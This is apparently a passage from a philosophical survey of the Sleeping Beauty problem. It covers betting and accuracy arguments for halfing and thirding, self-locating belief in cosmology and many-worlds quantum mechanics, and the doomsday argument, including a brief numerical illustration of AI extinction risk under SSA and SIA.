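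An evidential halfer in the blue room gives heads and edge a credence of 1/2 each. She expects 3/2 from Left. Choosing Right is evidence that she also chooses Right in the green room, so she expects 1/2 × 4 = 2 from Right. She therefore chooses Right, which is the worse option. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a Dutch book that works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders.

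### How much bets can settle

An agent can lose money without having a mistaken credence. Conitzer describes a game without a coin, called Three Awakenings. Researchers wake Beauty on three days, erase her memory each time and ask her to press Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her payout from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her payout from nothing to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

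Nobody disputes her credences here, which are 1/3 for each day. Her trouble is that she can't coordinate with herself. Conitzer then adds a coin with a 99 percent chance of heads. Heads leads to the same game, and tails leads to one that pays $100 for each press of Left. With the correct credence in heads, she still presses Right, for an expected payout of $99. If she had the two probabilities the wrong way round, she would do better, because she would press Left and her expected payout would be $201.

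These problems disappear in what Conitzer calls additive games, where no choice affects later wakings or what Beauty knows at them, and each choice affects the payout independently of the others. He proves that in every such game, a thirder who follows causal decision theory maximizes her expected total payout as calculated on Sunday. That calculation weights each possible waking by the probability of the toss result that leads to it. In the original puzzle, H1, T1 and T2 therefore get equal weight, as they do in the thirder's credences. A halfer gives too little weight to the tails wakings. Suppose Left pays 3 at a heads waking and Right pays 2 at each tails waking. The causal halfer compares 1/2 × 3 with 1/2 × 2 and chooses Left, for an expected total of 3/2. Choosing Right at both tails wakings would pay 4 in total, for an expected total of 1/2 × 4 = 2.

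The guarantee doesn't cover games in which the payoffs interact, as Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, shows with a Dutch book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. At each waking she may then say "deal". Doing so costs her $9 after heads. After tails it pays $6, once, and only if she says it on both days. If *q* is her credence, supposing tails, that she says "deal" at the other waking, a causal thirder values saying it now at

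1/3 × (−9) + 2/3 × 6*q* = 4*q* − 3

When *q* is above 3/4, she says it and loses $1 overall however the coin lands. A thirder who expects to stay silent at the other waking does best to stay silent now, so the Dutch book works only against those who expect to accept.

Conitzer thinks his theorem counts somewhat in favour of 1/3 without settling the matter. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should act on her present beliefs and stop caring about the total she expected on Sunday. Conitzer then imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate, so that her choices would match her beliefs. But there would then be no overall total to check those choices against.

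*The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) challenges the assumption that Beauty should maximize expected money, and supposes that she stakes a share of her wealth on each bet. Unlike the halfer, the thirder then achieves the fastest growth and avoids Dutch books. If Beauty is offered an even bet on tails at each waking, a thirder, whose credence in tails is 2/3, maximizes growth by staking a third of her wealth. Her wealth is multiplied by 4/3 twice after tails and by 2/3 once after heads, so after one tails run and one heads run she has 32/27 of her starting wealth. A halfer sees no advantage in the bet and stakes nothing.

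Stuart Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory holds that the right bet also depends on how Beauty values the payoffs of her other awakenings. If she adds up the payoffs of both tails awakenings, she should want winnings of £20 on heads for a £10 stake. If she averages them, £10 is enough. Armstrong presents the theory as a practical claim about how to secure certain gains, not as an account of ideal rationality.

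### Total and average error

The same choice between adding and averaging arises when the aim is accuracy rather than money. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, measure the error of a credence by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The squaring matters because, with plain distance, a forecaster who thinks rain 80 percent likely expects a smaller error from announcing 100 percent (0.2) than from announcing 80 percent (0.32). With squared distance, the honest 80 percent has the lowest expected error.

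Let *x* be Beauty's credence in heads whenever she wakes. Her error is (1 − *x*)² at a heads waking and *x*² at each tails waking. If she adds up the errors from all her wakings, the expected total is

1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × 2*x*²

The slope of this expression is 3*x* − 1, so its lowest point is at *x* = 1/3. There the expected total is 1/3, compared with 3/8 for a credence of 1/2. If she averages the two errors after tails, the expression becomes

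1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × *x*²

and its lowest point is at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A credence of 1/3 would give 5/18.

Kierland and Monton consider both aims permissible. Someone who adds the errors wants all her opinions to be accurate. Someone who averages them cares only about her present opinion and, not knowing which waking this is, uses the average as her best guess of its error. But the expected error of her present opinion depends on how likely she thinks each of H1, T1 and T2 is, and a thirder who uses her own credences to calculate it gets 1/3 again.

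They are more definite about the case where tails leads God to create a duplicate of Beauty instead of waking her twice. Beauty doesn't have to minimize someone else's errors, so they favour averaging and a credence of 1/2. They add that the reasoning behind 1/3 would make us ever more confident that the world splits into a billion copies every second, even if we started out thinking this very unlikely.

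### Beliefs that may not survive the night

Schwarz asks how someone should form beliefs when she knows she may lose information. In his version, the researchers erase Beauty's memories only after tails, so it might seem that after heads she can reason like anyone with a perfect memory. On Sunday she was sure that she would next wake on Monday, so when she wakes she should be sure that it is Monday and keep her credence in heads at 1/2. Schwarz calls this view steadfast halfing.

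But Beauty can't follow this policy only when the coin lands heads, because she doesn't know how it landed. If it landed tails, the policy would make her certain on Tuesday that it was Monday. Suppose she knows the coin landed tails. Certainty that it is Monday has a squared error of 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, for a total of 1. A credence of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 on each day, for a total of 1/2.

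Schwarz thinks the right policy cannot depend on how the coin actually landed. If it could, Beauty would have to be certain of heads whenever the coin had landed heads, and she could do that only by luck. So the possibility of forgetting should affect her beliefs even when the coin landed heads and her memory is intact.

He evaluates a policy by how accurate Beauty, on Sunday, can expect it to make her beliefs. When the resulting belief would occur twice, he averages the accuracy of the two occurrences. This gives H1 a weight of 1/2 and T1 and T2 a weight of 1/4 each, so the best policy is to wake with a credence of 1/2 in heads and 3/4 that it is Monday. Once she learns that it is Monday, the weights of H1 and T1 give a credence of 2/3 in heads, as Lewis held. Kierland and Monton get 1/2 at that point because they score only Monday's opinion and weight the scores by the coin's chances.

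Schwarz argues for averaging accuracy scores with an example that involves no memory loss. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons called Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and rebuilds it on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine also builds a copy on Tuesday. Adding the scores implies that Fred should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails, while averaging them keeps it at 1/2. Schwarz thinks the rise to 2/3 is wrong because Fred would violate Reflection by foreseeing the higher credence on Sunday without adopting it, even though his rationality is under no threat. If the scores are positive, adding them also implies that splitting into enough people with very inaccurate beliefs is better than remaining one person with accurate beliefs.

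This won't persuade everyone. Elga had already given up Reflection for Beauty, and Kierland and Monton report that many thirders feel compelled to extend their answer to duplicates. Averaging also has awkward results if applied too widely. Suppose you will die soon after waking if a coin lands heads and live a long life if it lands tails. You would hold your first belief about the coin for most of the short life but very little of the long one, so averaging over a whole life would favour waking up confident of heads. Schwarz averages only over the immediate results of an update, and admits he has no fully general rule. Ackermans argues that even this restricted principle has highly counterintuitive consequences, and that a plausible revision of it no longer supports halfing.

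Schwarz defends 1/2 as the result of the best policy, but he agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence supports heads only to degree 1/3, because being awake rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. He suspects that the dispute is really about whether people should always match their beliefs to their present evidence. Many arguments for 1/3 assume that they should. Halfers usually start from Beauty's earlier credence and ask what could justify changing it.

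The two standards diverge in a variant by Cian Dorr. The researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so that on Tuesday her memory of Monday returns within a minute. When no memory returns, she rules out that it is Tuesday after heads, and her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as in the dream argument. Schwarz accepts that answer and agrees that her evidence about the coin is now the same as in the original puzzle. But in the variant her new belief occurs twice whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the best policy leads to 1/3, while in the original it leads to 1/2.

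Titelbaum's framework for lost certainties instead compares a person's credences at two times. It requires them to agree once she supposes, at each time, whatever she is certain of only at the other. Suppose you learn that a die landed on an even number, so your credence in a six is 1/3, and you later forget this. Your credence in a six can return to 1/6 because your credence in a six given an even number is still 1/3. The rule doesn't rank policies by how well they cope with a risk of forgetting, so Titelbaum's argument for a credence in heads below 1/2 doesn't require choosing between totals and averages.

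Schwarz objects that some diachronic arguments for 1/3 use Beauty's earlier credences to constrain her opinion of the coin, but have her work out what day it is from her present evidence alone. He sees no good reason for the difference. Titelbaum's framework supplies one, because the claim that the coin lands heads keeps its truth-value overnight, while "today is Sunday" does not. Under Schwarz's recentering rule, someone with no risk of memory loss would stay certain of the date.

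## Consequences for cosmology, the doomsday argument and AI risk

A view about what Beauty should believe also applies to anyone who doesn't know where they are in a very large universe. In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014), the physicist Sean Carroll explains why cosmologists have taken up the puzzle. A multiverse contains many separate spacetimes, each with many observers. The spacetimes correspond to the ways the coin can land, and the observers correspond to Beauty's wakings. A cosmologist who asks what we should expect to observe has to spread credence over both the spacetimes and the observers within them.

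### Indifference and Boltzmann brains

Elga's indifference principle gives Monday and Tuesday equal credence given tails, because nothing in Beauty's experience or in the world favours either day. The same reasoning causes problems when a person can't tell their own position apart from ones in which nearly all of their beliefs would be false.

The best-known example is Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation and exist only for a moment, with random experiences. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is full of them. Suppose the evidence favours a theory on which most observers with exactly your evidence are Boltzmann brains. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a 2026 draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, sets out the choice this creates for a believer in indifference and credits it to recent work by Elga. You must either reject the theory,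 although you reached it by ordinary scientific methods, or conclude that you are probably hallucinating, in which case you can no longer trust the observations that supported the theory. A theory on which most people with your evidence live in computer simulations creates the same choice.

Dogramaci and colleagues explore a rule that favours observers who are not deceived. It multiplies the probability of being a deceived observer by a discount factor, say 1/10, relative to the probability of being an undeceived observer in the same world. The rule conflicts with a broader principle than Elga's, since Elga's compares only positions with the same evidence. Part of the rule's appeal is that many replies to scepticism justify trust in oneself but not in everyone else. Some philosophers argue, for instance, that nobody could inquire into anything without assuming that they themselves are not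 massively deceived, but a person can inquire while believing that other people are.

The discount brings back Beauty's conflict with chance. Suppose an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and then dies, and a fair coin determines who is born on Tuesday. After tails, it is another undeceived person in a green room. After heads, it is someone in a white room under green light, who is deceived about its colour. Tails divides its probability of 1/2 equally between the days, giving 1/4 to each. Heads divides its 1/2 in the ratio 10 to 1, giving 5/11 to Monday and 1/22 to Tuesday. Someone who learns that it is Monday should then have

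credence in heads = (5/11) ÷ (5/11 + 1/4) = 20/31

This is about 65 percent, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. A version of the rule closer to the thirder's view avoids this result by treating one's own existence as evidence for worlds with more undeceived observers.

Both versions violate Reflection. Suppose you are about to open your eyes and know that you will seem to see a red wall. You are 99 percent sure that the wall is red and give trick lighting a 1 percent chance. While your eyes are closed, nothing is deceiving you, so the discount does not apply. Once you open them, it lowers your credence in trick lighting to about 0.1 percent. You knew this would happen, so you could make yourself more confident that the lighting is normal just by choosing to look.

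Thirders can blame the drug for Beauty's conflict with the Reflection principle, but in this case your memory works perfectly. A narrower definition of "deceived" might exclude such cases. Dogramaci and colleagues have not found a principled, non-circular definition that does this and still counts Boltzmann brains as deceived.

### Does our universe point to others?

Life seems to require physical constants within a very narrow range. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, gives the example of gravity. If gravity had been a bit stronger, the universe would have collapsed moments after the Big Bang, and if it had been a bit weaker, matter would have flown apart too fast for molecules to form. Many people take this fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse, because with enough universes, at least one would probably have suitable constants by luck.

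Ian Hacking objected in 1987 that inferring other universes from the fact that ours supports life is like seeing someone roll a double six and inferring that they have been rolling dice all evening. Earlier rolls make it more likely that a double six came up at some point, but not that it would come up on this roll. Roger White argued similarly in 2000 that other universes do not make it any more likely that this one would support life. Titelbaum reached the same conclusion in an unpublished paper before discovering that White had already made the point.

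Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, agree that we should use the specific evidence that our own universe contains life. But they deny that White has shown this to be equally probable however many universes there are. Suppose each universe has a number on the outside, where its inhabitants can't read it. Universe One has the same chance of containing life whether or not Universe Two exists. But someone who says "my universe" doesn't know which of them it is, so the chance for Universe One does not settle how likely it was that "my universe" would contain life. That depends on how to treat self-locating evidence, and they compare three rules:

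- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group of observers that count for this purpose. This favours hypotheses on which a larger proportion of observers share your evidence.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** give more credence to hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist, in proportion to their number.
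- **Compartmentalized conditionalization:** take into account only that someone has your evidence. This is essentially the rule that several double halfers share.

If we treat each of Beauty's wakings as an observer and ignore the rest of her life, SSA gives the Lewisian halfer's answers, SIA gives the thirder's, and compartmentalized conditionalization gives the double halfer's.

Isaacs and colleagues test the rules on a small model in which the prior probability is 2/3 that there is one universe and 1/3 that there are four. Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours, with at most one observer inside. You find yourself in a black room. The table gives your resulting credence that there are four universes.

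| Rule | Every universe has an observer | Each universe has a 1 in 10 chance of an observer |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 33% | 63% |
| SIA | 67% | 67% |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 58% | 66% |

When life is rare, all three rules raise the credence above its starting value of 1/3. SIA raises it by the same amount whether or not life is rare, because four universes always have four times the expected number of observers in black rooms. White was right that this kind of argument is not really about fine-tuning.

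A stranger consequence of compartmentalized conditionalization is that reading a book can make you almost certain that a multiverse exists. Suppose you start with a one-in-a-million credence in a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ universes, then read a 410-page book of random letters. Someone is vastly more likely to read that exact book somewhere in such a multiverse than in a single universe, so the rule raises your credence close to 1. A history of the Napoleonic wars would have much the same effect. Titelbaum's example of the fly in Beauty's room raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

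Two theorems extend the main result to other rules. Under the first, our evidence supports the hypothesis of *n* universes over that of one whenever *n* is less than 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a single universe contains life. If *p* is one in a million, this covers every multiverse with fewer than a million universes. The second theorem covers any finite number of universes, but it also assumes that our evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe contained life.

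Both theorems apply to an idealized setting. Each universe's contents must be independent of the others' and have the same probabilities. A person's evidence can depend only on their own universe, and it must rule out there being no observers. Two worlds whose inhabited universes provide the same evidence must also keep their relative probabilities. Real multiverse theories may not meet these conditions. Isaacs and colleagues note that the universes in contemporary physics are not entirely separate, and that a God who wanted life in at least one universe would make a solitary universe more likely to have it.

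White's argument assumes the same independence between universes, so he can't dismiss the theorems on that ground. Titelbaum has a further difficulty, because his own updating framework supports the multiverse exactly as strongly as SIA does when Isaacs and colleagues apply it to their model. They give the universes visible labels, much as he gave Beauty's days coloured papers. They acknowledge that he may not welcome this use of his framework, because the model's prior probabilities are not credences that anyone ever held.

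### Many-worlds quantum mechanics

When a physicist measures a particle's spin, we normally suppose that the result is either up or down. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, dating back to Hugh Everett in 1957, both results occur. The world branches, and the physicist has one successor who sees up and another who sees down. Believers in many worlds still need to give each result a probability before the measurement, because we use such probabilities to test quantum mechanics. In the simplest case, each result has probability 1/2.

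Peter Lewis (2006), in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, argued that anyone who accepts this must be a halfer, and that a thirder must therefore reject many worlds. Suppose first that there is no coin, and Beauty knows that she will wake on both days and forget Monday's waking. Like the physicist, she has two later selves who remember the original self but not each other's experiences. If the physicist should give "I will see up" a probability of 1/2, although a successor is certain to see it, then on Sunday Beauty should give "I will wake on Monday" a probability of 1/2. It is as if a second coin decided which of the two days she wakes on. With the original coin restored, Beauty expects one waking after heads and, in effect, one after tails, so waking gives her no reason to favour tails.

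In *A thirder and an Everettian*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply that the physicist's future branches but Beauty's does not. After tails, she wakes on both days in a single world, so on Sunday she should be certain of both wakings. They think Lev Vaidman's account could strengthen the comparison. It bases the physicist's probabilities on the ignorance of successors who have not yet looked at the result, and Beauty's later selves are similarly ignorant. But if the account implies that Beauty should doubt on Sunday that she will wake on Monday, they would count this against it.

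Alastair Wilson, in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, finds this reply incomplete because Papineau and Durà-Vilà have not explained why the difference between days and branches should matter. Once Beauty is awake, she is unsure which day it is, just as a successor who has not looked is unsure which branch he is on.

Bradley's own answer comes from a related problem. Suppose someone unsure whether many worlds is true measures a spin and sees up. If many worlds is true, a successor was certain to see up, while on a one-world theory the probability was only 1/2. The result seems to support many worlds, but so would seeing down. Bradley points out that, by this reasoning, the ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds by observing the weather. He thinks Titelbaum's coloured-papers argument for 1/3 leads to the same absurdity, because red is also certain to appear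 after tails but not after heads.

Wilson agrees with Bradley that neither the spin result nor the colour is evidence of this kind, so he defends 1/3 without appealing to the papers. When Beauty wakes, she can no longer rule out that she has inadmissible evidence about the coin, so her credence need not match its chance. Elga's argument then leads her to 1/3. But no chance process determines whether many worlds is true, so a measurement doesn't affect someone's credence in the theory in the same way.

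This lets a thirder believe in many worlds, but it makes the answer depend on whether chance is involved. Wilson suspects that the answer might be 1/2 if Beauty's second waking depended instead on whether a mathematical theorem was false. In reply, Bradley rejects both the defence of 1/3 and the proposed difference between the cases.

Zhang accepts Peter Lewis's comparison and adds a more direct argument for 1/2. If researchers toss a quantum coin, the world splits once, into a heads world and a tails world. The Born rule, which physicists use to calculate quantum probabilities, gives each a probability of 1/2. Waking Beauty twice in the tails world doesn't split it again. Na'ama Hallakoun, Berry Groisman and Vaidman had given equal weight to the four combinations of coin and day, removed the one in which Beauty stays asleep, and scaled up the other three to 1/3 each. Zhang objects that the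 Born rule gives weights to worlds, not to days within them, and that the scaling up is a mistake.

Thirders can agree that the two worlds have equal weight, just as they agree that an ordinary coin is fair. They deny that Beauty's credence in each outcome should still be 1/2 when she doesn't know what day it is. The Born rule does not settle this disagreement, so it remains in the quantum version.

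### The doomsday argument and AI risk

The doomsday argument, developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, closely resembles Beauty's step from waking to learning that it is Monday. It is not among the ten topics in the abstract of Titelbaum's survey. Suppose there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total, and you consider the two equally likely before thinking about your place among them. You then take into account that you are roughly the 100 billionth human.

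Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random human. The probability of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is smaller and 1 in 200 trillion if it is larger. It is 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total, so

credence in the smaller total = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1) ≈ 99.9 percent

SIA has you first update on the fact that you exist. The larger total includes 1,000 times as many people, so your existence favours it by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, which returns your credence to 50 percent.

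In Beauty's case, heads corresponds to the smaller total number of humans, and "it is Monday" corresponds to an early birth rank. Learning that it is Monday raises a Lewisian halfer's credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, just as SSA favours the smaller total. It brings a thirder's credence back up from 1/3 to 1/2, just as SIA returns yours to 50 percent. A double halfer's credence stays at 1/2, because Beauty was certain to wake on Monday, just as someone was certain to be the 100 billionth human.

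Bradley defends the doomsday argument by imagining a world that contains either one person or two, each in a numbered cubicle and unable to see whether anyone else exists. You learn that you are person 1. If there is only one person, you were certain to be person 1, but if there are two, you might have been person 2. So learning your number supports the hypothesis that you are alone. The argument requires only that you could have been person 2, not that you were equally likely to be either person. The double halfer's rule implies that learning your number should make no difference, which Bradley finds implausible. A defender of SIA can accept his reasoning about the number and add that your existence had already favoured the hypothesis that there are two people.

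SSA can give alarming results even when the known risk is tiny. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in the year 2200. If it fails, humanity will certainly survive for a billion years and spread beyond the galaxy. Under SSA, we should be almost certain that the device will destroy all life, because if it failed, only a tiny fraction of all the people who ever lived would live as early as we do.

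The rule also gives Beauty problematic credences once we count moments outside the experiment. Dogramaci and colleagues show that if we include one moment on Sunday, SSA gives her a credence of 3/5 in heads on Sunday, before the coin toss. When she wakes, her credence is 3/7, and it approaches 1/3 as we include more outside moments. The Lewisian halfer's 1/2 therefore depends on leaving those moments out.

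SIA avoids the doomsday conclusion but has its own problem, which Nick Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". The philosopher tells physicists not to bother running an experiment to decide between two theories, because one implies that far more observers exist and is therefore almost certainly true. Bradley argues that defenders of SIA already face a real case of this. Many worlds implies vastly more observers than a one-world theory, so they should strongly favour it simply because they exist. On his view, learning which branch you are on supports neither theory, so no later step cancels this effect. Isaacs and colleagues find such results counterintuitive but not decisive. If more people exist, it may be natural to think that you were more likely to be one of them.

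A thirder could avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem by following Wilson and applying the thirder's shift only to questions that chance decides. But if chance doesn't decide how many humans there will be, this thirder can no longer use SIA to cancel the doomsday argument.

Neither SSA nor SIA relies on facts about artificial intelligence to update the probability of extinction. The doomsday argument starts with a probability of early extinction, whatever its cause, and raises it. Suppose a forecaster studies how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, and estimates a 1 percent chance that AI will end humanity after 200 billion people have lived. Otherwise, the forecaster expects the total to reach 200 trillion. SSA raises the 1 percent to about 91 percent, while SIA leaves it unchanged. The SSA figure also depends on who counts as an observer, and Isaacs and colleagues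 include supercomputers among the doubtful cases. If supercomputers count, a future in which AI replaces humanity might contain a great many observers, and our early place among them would be evidence against that future.
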